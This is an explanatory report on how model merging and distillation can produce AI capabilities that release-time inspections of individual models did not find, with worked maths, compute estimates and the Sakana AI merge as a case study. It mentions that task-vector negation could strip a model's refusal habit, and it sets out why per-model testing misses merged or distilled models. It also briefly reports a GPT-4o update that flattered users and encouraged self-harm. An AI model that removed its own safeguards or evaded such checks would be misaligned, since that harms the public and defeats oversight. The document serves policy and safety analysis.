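# Model merging and distillation as cheap routes to capabilities no inspected model had

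## What inspecting a model can show, and how models acquire skills from each other

Model merging and distillation are two ways to give an artificial intelligence (AI) model new skills without training it from scratch. In merging, a developer combines the numbers inside two or more existing models by arithmetic. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Both techniques are routine and cheap. They also make it harder to keep certain skills, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, out of general circulation. The obvious way to enforce such a limit is to test each model around the time of its release, but merging or distillation creates a new model that may be able to do things none of the tested models could.

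### Weights and inspections

A language model is a neural network, a program that uses billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn its input into output. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model does, so anyone with a copy of them has the model's skills. Developers usually start by training a base model on trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, to produce a chat assistant or a programming tool, for example. One base model can have thousands of fine-tuned descendants.

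Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. They point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never undo the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

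Inspection here means testing one model as it stands on a given day to decide whether it has a restricted capability. The inspector runs a set of tests, compares the results with a threshold, and reaches a verdict on one file of weights. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter for biological content off. It compared their scores with those of human experts and other models, and its results describe those two versions as they were that week.

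Governments also inspect models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished on July 8, so for three weeks anyone could download the model, alter it and combine it with others before it had been assessed. CAISI's main finding was that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Tse and colleagues propose something closer to a pass mark than a comparison like this, with a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

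Assessments of GLM-5.2 varied with the choice of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran it on narrow tasks, which measure specific hacking skills, and on longer exercises called ranges, which measure how well a model works autonomously. It performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. On coding, Z.ai, the model's developer, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own software-engineering test. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISI cautioned that the results came from a small set of benchmarks.

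A model that writes a working exploit during a test has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says testing can find concrete failures but offers no quantifiable assurance that none remain. In Tse and colleagues' terms, ordinary testing gives a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and for open weights the worst includes whatever a skilled person can bring out by changing them.

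### Merging and distillation

Merging makes a new model directly from the weights of existing ones, its parents, with no further training. The simplest recipe is a weighted average. If A and B are the weights of the parents, the merged model has the weights

(1 − α) · A + α · B,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of B. The result is one model of the same size, which costs no more to run than either parent. More elaborate recipes stack layers from different parents, or work with task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned models and their base.

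Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why averaging weights works mostly among models fine-tuned from the same base model. The units in each hidden layer of a network have no natural order, so a network with *k* hidden layers of *n* units each has (*n*!)^*k* arrangements of the same weights that all compute the same thing. Two networks trained from separate random starts will almost certainly have different arrangements, and averaging them mixes up unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from one base model keep its arrangement and also stay close to each other. Closeness matters because, under standard assumptions, the error of an equal average of two models exceeds their mean error by at most a constant times the squared distance between them.

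Distillation needs none of this. A developer sends questions to one model, the teacher, and collects its answers, often with the reasoning traces (the steps written before the answer). The developer then fine-tunes another model, the student, on this collection. The two models can differ in size, design and ancestry.

For enforcement, the difference that matters between merging and distillation is the access each requires. Merging requires the parent models' weights, so in practice people can merge only open-weight models or their own. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, which any paying customer of a closed model can get. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the best closed models in hacking skill by 4 to 7 months. Outsiders who merge are therefore limited to models that lag the frontier, while those who distil can draw on the best closed models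 as far as the owners' filters and terms of service allow.

### What the two techniques cost

The usual measure of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most cases:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP.
- Generating text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP.

The 2 counts the roughly one multiplication and one addition that each weight performs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this accounting, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same ratio of backward to forward computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that when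 a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active parameters count. They also checked the training rule against a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

A small example comes from the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). There the European Commission works out the training cost of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

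6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Suppose a developer wants to distil a skill into this model from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, using one billion tokens of the teacher's answers. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the student on them once takes 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total is about 0.3% of the compute used in the student's original training. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which training runs typically achieve 20% to 60%. At 40%, a single chip would finish the student's training in about 16 hours. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, and a developer who buys them pays for that computing as a customer.

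Merging takes very little compute by comparison. Averaging two models of 3.8 billion parameters takes about three operations per weight, or 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about as much as the merged model uses to generate one and a half tokens. These estimates leave out failed attempts and the labour of choosing good questions or good parent models, which may well require more resources than the computation. The compute is still small enough that a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop anyone from using these methods.

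### The argument against testing models one at a time

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) made an early case that testing models individually is inadequate, because people can misuse safe models in combination. The argument applies to merging and distillation roughly as follows.

1. Inspectors test each model by itself, and each verdict covers one file of weights.
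2. Anyone with two models that passed, or with one such model and access to a stronger model's answers, can make another model at little cost.
3. The new model can have a restricted capability that inspectors found in none of the models that passed.
4. Nobody tests the new model.

If all four hold, inspectors can do their work perfectly and a restricted capability can still end up in circulation.

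The second premise is close to arithmetic. The fourth is about law and habit, and for now it looks mostly true. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem. Testing possible combinations in advance would be far harder, because a thousand approved models make 499,500 pairs, and each pair can be mixed in different proportions. Few developers test even altered versions of their own models. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to make it dangerous by fine-tuning before release.

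Tse and colleagues want to change the first premise by asking developers to consider the whole range of variants that others could make from a model. They list merging and distillation among the methods to try. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, co-wrote their framework, so the idea has some support among the companies concerned. The approach would help a good deal with fine-tuning but less with merging, because a developer cannot test a merge with a model that somebody else will publish next year.

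Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers a proof of it for a simple abstract system. Suppose one agent has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield a forbidden capability *f*. Neither agent can reach *f* alone, but together they can. Spera, who works at a software company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is minimal. He also gives some evidence that such joint requirements are common, having found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools.

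The proof is sound, but it carries over only partly to merging. In Spera's system, once a capability is present, it stays. That holds for two agents working side by side, but averaging two sets of weights into one may lose capabilities, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Erben and colleagues think that even when models work side by side, the group rarely shows capabilities beyond those of its members, and that merging usually brings diminishing returns for the computing it takes.

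### Three meanings of a capability no inspected model had

People disagree partly because the phrase covers three different events: joining, transfer and surpassing. The cases below are grouped the same way.

Joining puts two skills from separate models into one model. Inspectors may have seen both skills and judged each harmless. A model that knows a lot of chemistry and a model that is good at planning long projects could both pass inspection, but a merge of the two might not. Both skills have to survive the merge, and Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much of a trait remains when only one parent has it. They worked with adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an unchanged base model. They trained one adapter on bad medical advice, which as a side effect made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.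 When they mixed in a harmless adapter at a 40% share, the model kept 37% of its bad medical habit and 10% of the side effect. At an equal share, only 1% of the side effect remained. When both parents had the side effect, an equal mix kept 95% of it. A plain average can therefore weaken traits that only one parent has, which are the ones joining needs to preserve, though by different amounts for different traits.

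Transfer means that a skill moves from a teacher model into a student model that had already passed inspection. Distillation is the natural way to do this, and the student's earlier inspection is no evidence about skills it gains afterward. Inspectors may never have seen the teacher. Or they may have found the skill in it and accepted the model because its developer offered it only behind safeguards such as filters and account checks. In that case, the phrase "no inspected model had" is not strictly accurate, but the skill is now in weights without those safeguards, possibly weights that anyone can download.

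Surpassing, the strongest claim, means that the result does something better than every parent and teacher. Even an inspector who had tested all of them with their safeguards off would miss the improvement. Zhou and Rodolà also tested this directly. They merged two adapters that answer questions about another model's internal signals, one trained to classify the signals and one to answer questions about that model's instructions. They tested the adapters on a task that neither parent had trained on, recovering a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. Neither parent scored above 9.5%, while an adapter trained on both original tasks together scored 23.7%. Merges of the parents, by several methods, scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge scored slightly higher than the better parent, which is a weak form of surpassing, but only about half as high as the jointly trained adapter.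 Zhou and Rodolà attribute the shortfall to geometry, because on Qwen3-8B, one of their two base models here, no weighted mix of the parents could reproduce more than about 40% of the joint adapter's weights, measured by squared size. They merged only adapters, on fairly small models, so merges of whole models could behave differently.

Claims that a merged model surpasses its parents also depend on how thoroughly someone tested the parents. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a merged model that beats its parents may have gained a skill, or it may be showing one that a parent already had but nobody had managed to elicit.

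## Task arithmetic: adding and subtracting skills in the weights

Most of today's merging recipes go back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which treats what a model learns during fine-tuning as a list of numbers. A developer can add that list to another model, subtract it, or combine it with other such lists. If skills always added up this way, a developer could merge two harmless models into a dangerous one with a few lines of code. In practice, the arithmetic works well on image models, but on language models it works for some combinations and fails badly for others.

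### Task vectors

Write θ_base for the weights of a base model and θ_i for its weights after fine-tuning on task *i*. The task vector is the difference between them, with one entry per weight:

τ_i = θ_i − θ_base.

A merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of task vectors:

θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_i τ_i.

Each λ_i scales one task vector. Adding a single task vector with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding two with λ = ½ each gives the average of the two fine-tuned models. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out data. Sakana AI later automated this kind of search to build a Japanese mathematics model.

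### Addition, negation and analogy

The first tests of addition used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images to text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and land use in satellite photographs. Models that merged two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the best model that merged all eight kept 91.2%.

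They also tried to improve a model at tasks it already knew. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small Google text model, on four language tests, then found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. For each test, they added the one task vector that helped most on held-back data. The average score rose from 78.1 for the fine-tuned model to 78.6, a small gain given that they had 427 candidates to choose from.

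Negation removes a trait by first training a copy of the model to have more of it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting that task vector from the original model cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, compared with 1.8% after fine-tuning on polite comments. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. On the largest CLIP model, negation cut average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general image test fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size barely affected the unwanted tasks, so the direction of the change mattered. The arithmetic is the same for good traits, so someone could also try to subtract a habit of refusing dangerous requests.

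Analogy produces a task vector for a task without labelled examples. If A is to B as C is to D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

Ilharco and colleagues built a model to judge whether Amazon product reviews were positive, without using any labelled Amazon reviews. They took the task vector for judging Yelp reviews, added one for predicting Amazon text and subtracted one for predicting Yelp text, an operation called task analogy. The resulting T5-base model scored 92.7%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained only to judge Yelp reviews and 93.2% for one trained on labelled Amazon reviews. In a similar experiment with photographs and sketches, analogies raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as a hundred labelled examples would. Analogy comes closest to what worries inspectors, because the merged model improves at a task none of its parents had trained on.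 But in these tests, the starting models could already do most of the task.

### Interference, worked through on three weights

Real task vectors have billions of entries, but three are enough to show what goes wrong. Models A and B below share a base.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| Model B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
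| τ_A | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| τ_B | 0 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| τ_A + τ_B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Merged by adding (λ = 1) | 1.4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Merged by averaging (λ = ½) | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.1 |

Adding works perfectly on the first two weights because only one model changed each of them. Fine-tuning lowered the third weight in A and raised it in B, so the sum of +0.2 is smaller than B's change and in the opposite direction to A's. Averaging causes a second problem by halving A's change to weight 1 and B's change to weight 2, even though the other model left those weights unchanged. Researchers call both effects interference.

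Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a repair in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest entries and setting the rest to zero. The standard setting keeps 20%, which in a test on eleven models performed about as well as the full vectors.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the positive and negative changes and taking the side with the larger total.
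3. Average only the changes that agree with the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

If TIES keeps two of the three entries in each task vector in the example, trimming changes nothing, because each vector already has a zero. On weight 3, B's change of +0.3 outweighs A's −0.1, so TIES chooses the plus sign, keeps B's whole change and discards A's. The merged task vector is (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), and the merged weights are (1.4, −0.1, 2.3). If TIES kept only one entry per vector, it would discard both changes to weight 3, which would stay at 2.0. TIES resolves conflicts by discarding changes, so it works if those changes were unimportant.

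Yadav and colleagues found that the fine-tuned T5-large parents averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. Merging them by plain averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9. TIES closed 3.6 of the 15.5 points between task arithmetic and the parents.

DARE is the other standard repair. In the version that *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes, it drops each entry of a task vector at random with probability *p* and divides the remaining entries by 1 − *p*, which leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged. With *p* = 0.5, τ_A might become (0.8, 0, 0) and τ_B (0, 0.8, 0), which would remove the conflict on weight 3. A conflict remains only if both entries are kept, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)², or 25% at *p* = 0.5 and 1% at *p* = 0.9. But at *p* = 0.9 every remaining change is ten times its original size, so the method depends on a model tolerating a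 few large changes in place of many small ones.

### Why addition works when it does

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, meaning that moving the weights along one hardly moves them along another. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. However, near-orthogonality in the weights does not guarantee that the model's behaviour on different tasks stays separate.

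Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the missing property and named it weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector changes the output only on inputs that belong to its own task. For an input *x* from task *t*, this means

f(x; θ_base + Σ α_i τ_i) = f(x; θ_base + α_t τ_t),

where *f* is the model's output and the α_i are scaling factors. On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, the merged model must behave like the base.

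They also tested another explanation, that fine-tuning might move the weights so little that the output changes in proportion to the change in weights, so adding weights would amount to adding outputs. They replaced each CLIP model with its linear approximation around the base model and added the same eight task vectors. For the largest model, average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 75.2%, so the proportional part alone could not explain why addition worked. When they fine-tuned the linear approximation from the start, the merged model reached 88.5%, better than the ordinary method.

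Disentanglement comes from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not find it in networks with random weights. It also holds mainly near the base model. They found that the merged model and the corresponding single-task model rarely gave different answers there, but disagreed more often once the scaling factors went above 1.

In a perfectly disentangled merge, the model handles each task exactly as the matching parent would at the same scaling. This theory therefore supports the worry that a merged model could combine skills no inspected parent had together, but not the worry that it could exceed its parents at those skills. The definition also assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common, so it does not cover problems that need two skills at once, such as chemistry and long-range planning, which inspectors would probably care about most.

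Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved when addition succeeds, though for a very simple model. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a single layer, and it sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a pattern that determines the right answer, and α now stands for the overlap between two tasks' patterns, from −1 to 1. They add the first task vector in full and the second multiplied by λ. If α is zero or positive, the merged model does well on both tasks when

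λ ≥ 1 − α + β,

where β is a small constant, provided λ is not too large. The first task vector already supplies a share α of what the second task needs, so the second vector has to supply only the rest. If α is negative, no value of λ works, because the second task needs a positive λ and the first a negative one.

Experiments in which models labelled coloured handwritten digits as odd or even were consistent with the proof. The merged model scored 3.1 and 5.7 points below the specialists when colour was a clue in one task and irrelevant in the other, and 16.7 and 33.7 points below them when the colours meant opposite things in the two tasks.

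The proof also shows that a suitable combination of task vectors can handle a task no parent trained on, as long as the task's pattern overlaps with that of at least one parent's task. In the digit experiments, 1.2 times one task vector minus 0.6 times another scored 91.7% on a third task. This surpassed the parents, which scored 88.1% and 45.1%, and came close to the 92.2% from direct fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues found the two multipliers by testing a grid of values on the third task, so getting this result required knowing what to look for and having a test for it.

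### The need for a shared base model

All of these results assume that the parents started from the same base model, because separately trained networks arrange their hidden units differently. Many models meet this condition. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face made from a single version of BERT, an early Google language model. But a shared base is not always enough. A paper by He and colleagues cites a merge of CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat that performed badly, although both models descend from Meta's Llama 2.

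The main way to relax the condition is to rearrange one network before merging. As Song and Zheng describe it, software pairs the units in each layer that play the most similar roles, then reorders one network's units to match the other's, so that averaging combines corresponding parts. Even aligned networks can differ in how strongly their units typically respond, so a further step may rescale the responses. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) cites a 2025 method by Rinaldi and colleagues that uses the same idea to transfer task vectors to a newer release of a base model. If that becomes reliable, a task vector made for one model could keep working on its successors.

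The large evaluations of language model merging have so far covered only models with a common base, so nobody has a good estimate of how often merging models with different bases succeeds.

### How often merges fall below their parents

Merged language models usually do worse than each specialist in its own field, even when the specialists share a base model. He and colleagues trained specialists in mathematics, coding, languages, following instructions and safety, all from Llama and Gemma models, and merged each set of five in eight ways. The best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' scores with bases of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and over 90% with bases of 8 to 9 billion. He and colleagues note that a study led by Yadav, on closed Google models of up to 64 billion parameters, also found that stronger bases merge better. The open-weight models that most concern regulators are larger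 than most of the models in these tests, so merging them may lose less performance. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) also found that merged models generally perform between their parent models.

Hitit and colleagues tested published models rather than specialists made for the experiment. They took twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, merged random selections, and averaged the scores on sixteen general tests. With task arithmetic, 49% of two-model merges beat the base model, as did 88% of four-model merges and every merge of six or more. The gains were small, averaging about one point when all twelve models were merged. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their own base on these tests, so merging several of them may mostly have cancelled the damage that specialising had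 done to each. TIES stayed very close to the base model, and two newer methods that rework the main directions of the task vectors got worse as the number of models grew.

The comparison with the best fine-tuned model is less useful. Hitit and colleagues report that task arithmetic reliably beat that model for three of the four bases when they merged enough models. But in the same results, nine of the twelve individual Qwen3 4B models also score above the supposed best one, so the reference score for Qwen3 4B is clearly too low. For Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of four or more models reached the reference score. This negative result is safer, because correcting the score upwards would only widen the gap.

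Averages over many tests can hide a collapse on one of them. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) looked at the worst-hit task in each merge. They drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 Mistral-7B adapters, each trained on a different task, and merged each group. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30% below the original adapter on at least one task. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original scores on every task.

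Accuracy after merging depended far more on which tasks were merged than on the method. When eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B were merged by plain averaging, accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. None of the other four methods did much better on the pronoun test. DARE often lost the most accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, its average loss was 63%, compared with 17% for plain averaging.

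Cao and colleagues trace the losses to how differently the parents represent the same input internally. If two parents' internal states are a distance Δ apart, no merging method can produce a model less than Δ/2 from both. Their measure of this distance tracked the losses well. In one group, replacing the least compatible task reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18%. Failure rates for random merges are a poor guide to what a determined person could do, because that person can choose compatible parents, make dozens of merges and keep the one that works.

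The most severe failures come from merging models that have moved far from their base. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 merges. Seven fell more than ten points below the base model or lost the ability to predict ordinary text, while the other fifteen stayed within a point of the base or beat it. Lee and colleagues chose which models to combine, so these results don't give a general failure rate. One failure was an equal merge of two Qwen2.5-7B specialists, one in mathematics and one in coding, which is the kind of merge needed to join two skills. The parents averaged 61.5 and 64.8 on six general tests, and the merge averaged 49.5. The merge solved 22% of school mathematics problems, while each parent solved more than 80%. Using DARE to drop nine in ten entries of each task vector lowered the merge's average on the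 general tests to 30.0.

Sign conflict, which TIES was designed to fix, did not predict these failures. Lee and colleagues found that, if anything, merges with more sign conflict did better. They measure interference at each weight by the variance of the task vectors' entries. In the three-weight example, the entries are 0.4 and 0 for weight 1, and −0.1 and 0.3 for weight 3. Both pairs have a variance of 0.04, although only the second has a sign conflict. They calculate a score from the average variance before merging, and a high score flagged five of the seven failures and none of the successes. They recorded predictions for fourteen merges in advance, and twelve of the predictions were correct.

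The size of the task vectors predicted failure about as well as the disagreement between them did. This may explain why Cao and colleagues found no link between losses and four other measures of conflict in the weights, since all four are ratios or angles that don't depend on the vectors' overall size.

Lee and colleagues also propose a fix, PRISM, which averages the task vectors and then shrinks the result heavily wherever interference is high. It raised the merged mathematics and coding model's score on the general tests to 67.8, close to the base model's 68.0, but it changed the weights only 2.2% as much as plain averaging did. On harder mathematics problems the merged model scored 30.2, far below the mathematics specialist's 53.6. Its coding was slightly better than the base model's, but PRISM prevented the collapse mostly by discarding what the specialists had learned.

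Lee and colleagues then deliberately made a merge fail. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the two merged without harm. They continued training both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Each model improved in its own field, but their merge scored 20 points below the base model. Ilharco and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in 2022, when higher learning rates made their task vectors add up less well. Skills that need long or aggressive training are probably the hardest to combine by simple arithmetic, while light fine-tuning changes the weights little and leaves models that merge easily.

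## Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model

In March 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a model for solving mathematics problems in Japanese, made by merging three existing models. It scored 52% on a test of 250 problems, while the best of the three parents scored 30%. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called evolutionary merging. A program proposes merging settings, builds and scores the merged models, and uses the scores to propose better settings. Most of the resulting capability comes from two ordinary skills, Japanese and school mathematics, now working together in one model, though it seems at first like something that nobody testing the parents would have found.

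### The parents and the test

All three parents descend from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, so they meet the shared-base condition. Shisa Gamma is a general Japanese model. WizardMath and Abel are mathematics models that work mainly in English. Sakana AI (2024) reports that its researchers first tried to combine such models by hand and found no good recipe. Shisa Gamma was difficult to merge because its immediate predecessor had been trained from the base on another 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and models that differ that much from their base tend to merge badly.

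The test problems come from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems made by translating the first 250 test problems of the English-language set GSM8K into several languages. Akiba and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its last number was right and a language detector classified the reasoning as Japanese. Each model was given one attempt per problem and no worked examples.

The team translated the remaining 1,069 problems of the GSM8K test set into Japanese and used them for the search, so that it wouldn't tune the merge to the test problems. They had first tried GSM8K's training set, but the open mathematics models had already trained on it, so their scores on it were misleading.

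### How the search works

The merge combined TIES with DARE and had two settings for each of the three parent models. The weight sets how strongly the parent's task vector counts, and the density sets what share of the vector's entries the merge keeps. An algorithm called CMA-ES searched for the best values of these six settings.

1. It starts with a guess of 0.5 for every setting and a spread of 1/6 around it.
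2. It draws a batch of candidates at random from that region. The batch size follows the rule 4 + ⌊3 ln *n*⌋, where *n* is the number of settings, so six settings give nine candidates.
3. For each candidate, the program builds the merged model and has it answer all 1,069 problems. The share of correct answers is the candidate's score.
4. The algorithm ranks the batch and moves the centre of the region towards the better candidates. It also stretches the region in directions that have been paying off and narrows it in the others.
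5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the program has tried 1,000 candidates, which takes about 111 rounds. The candidate with the best score becomes the final model and takes the 250-problem test.

Six numbers are far too few to store the answers to a thousand problems, so the merged model's abilities must come from its parent models.

A person would probably not have tried the winning settings. The three weights were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes, whereas a plain average would have diluted them. The density was highest for Shisa Gamma. Akiba and colleagues attribute this to its long Japanese training, which packs more information into the task vector and makes entries harder to drop. They also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but this did not notably improve the results.

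### Stacking layers

A second search changed the order in which the model uses its weights, but not the weights themselves. A Mistral model of this size has 32 layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, alters it and passes it to the next layer. Layer stacking builds a new model by sending tokens through layers from two different models. Hobbyists had been doing this by hand, nearly always with the same recipe, and called it Frankenmerging.

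The two parent models have 64 layers in total. The program lists these layers in order three times, which gives 192 slots, and the search includes or skips the layer in each slot. There are 2¹⁹² possible models, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so the search algorithm, CMA-ES, can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

Stacking causes a problem that averaging does not. During training, each layer adapted to the numbers that came from the layer before it. If layer 10 of one model suddenly feeds layer 20 of another, those numbers may be much larger or smaller than layer 20 can handle. The search therefore also chooses a multiplier *W*ᵢⱼ for each jump:

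input to layer *j* = *W*ᵢⱼ × output of layer *i*.

The multiplier stays at 1 when a layer follows its usual predecessor. When the team set every multiplier in the finished model to 1, performance fell by more than 20 percent. A multiplier can correct only the size of the numbers, and it did not help when one parent had been fine-tuned much longer than the other. Akiba and colleagues suspect that in such cases the same position in the list stands for different things in the two parents.

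| Model | Mathematics in Japanese, no examples | Mathematics in Japanese, worked examples in the prompt | General Japanese (average of nine tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 52.0 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Stacked layers (Abel and Shisa Gamma) | 36.4 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Merged weights, then stacked with Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 40.0 | 66.2 |

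Adding layer stacking to the merged model raised its score from 52.0 to 55.2, or eight more problems out of 250. This improvement could be luck, because on a test this small each score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The stacked model has 10 billion parameters, takes more compute to run, and did worse than the plain merge in the other two columns. The evidence for the weight merge is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding layer stacking.

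### How much the search added

Merging the same three parents with settings from a popular tutorial gave much worse results. TIES alone scored 4.4, below every parent, and a hand-made stack of layers scored zero. TIES with DARE scored 35.2, so someone following the tutorial could have slightly beaten the best parent without any search, but the search added another 17 points.

Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems. WizardMath with a small adapter did best, scoring 43.2, but its general Japanese score fell from 60.1 to 55.9. Both methods used the same data, but the comparison favors merging because it used more computing. At 300 tokens per problem, fine-tuning for three passes through the data takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what the merging search used.

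To test how much the choice of parents matters, the team added irrelevant models, such as a German, an Arabic and a biomedical one. With a slightly changed method, a merge of the three original parents scored 50.0. Adding four irrelevant models lowered the score to 48.4, and adding eight lowered it to 40.8, which was still well above any parent's score. Someone who wants a particular skill can therefore include a few doubtful candidates and leave the selection to the search, provided the useful models are among them.

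The result also held with different parent models. A version that used Arithmo2, another mathematics model, instead of WizardMath scored 52.4, and anyone can download it as Sakana AI's *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B*. A merge of two models built from Meta's Llama 2 13B scored 31.2, while its parents scored 13.2 and 8.0.

### What the search cost

Nearly all of the computing went into answering problems. Suppose that reading a problem and writing the answer takes 300 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the search for the merged weights took

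2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 300 × 1,069 × 1,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Answers twice as long would double the figure. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 4 × 10¹⁸. Training a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of Japanese takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 900 times as much as the search, which reused the results of that training.

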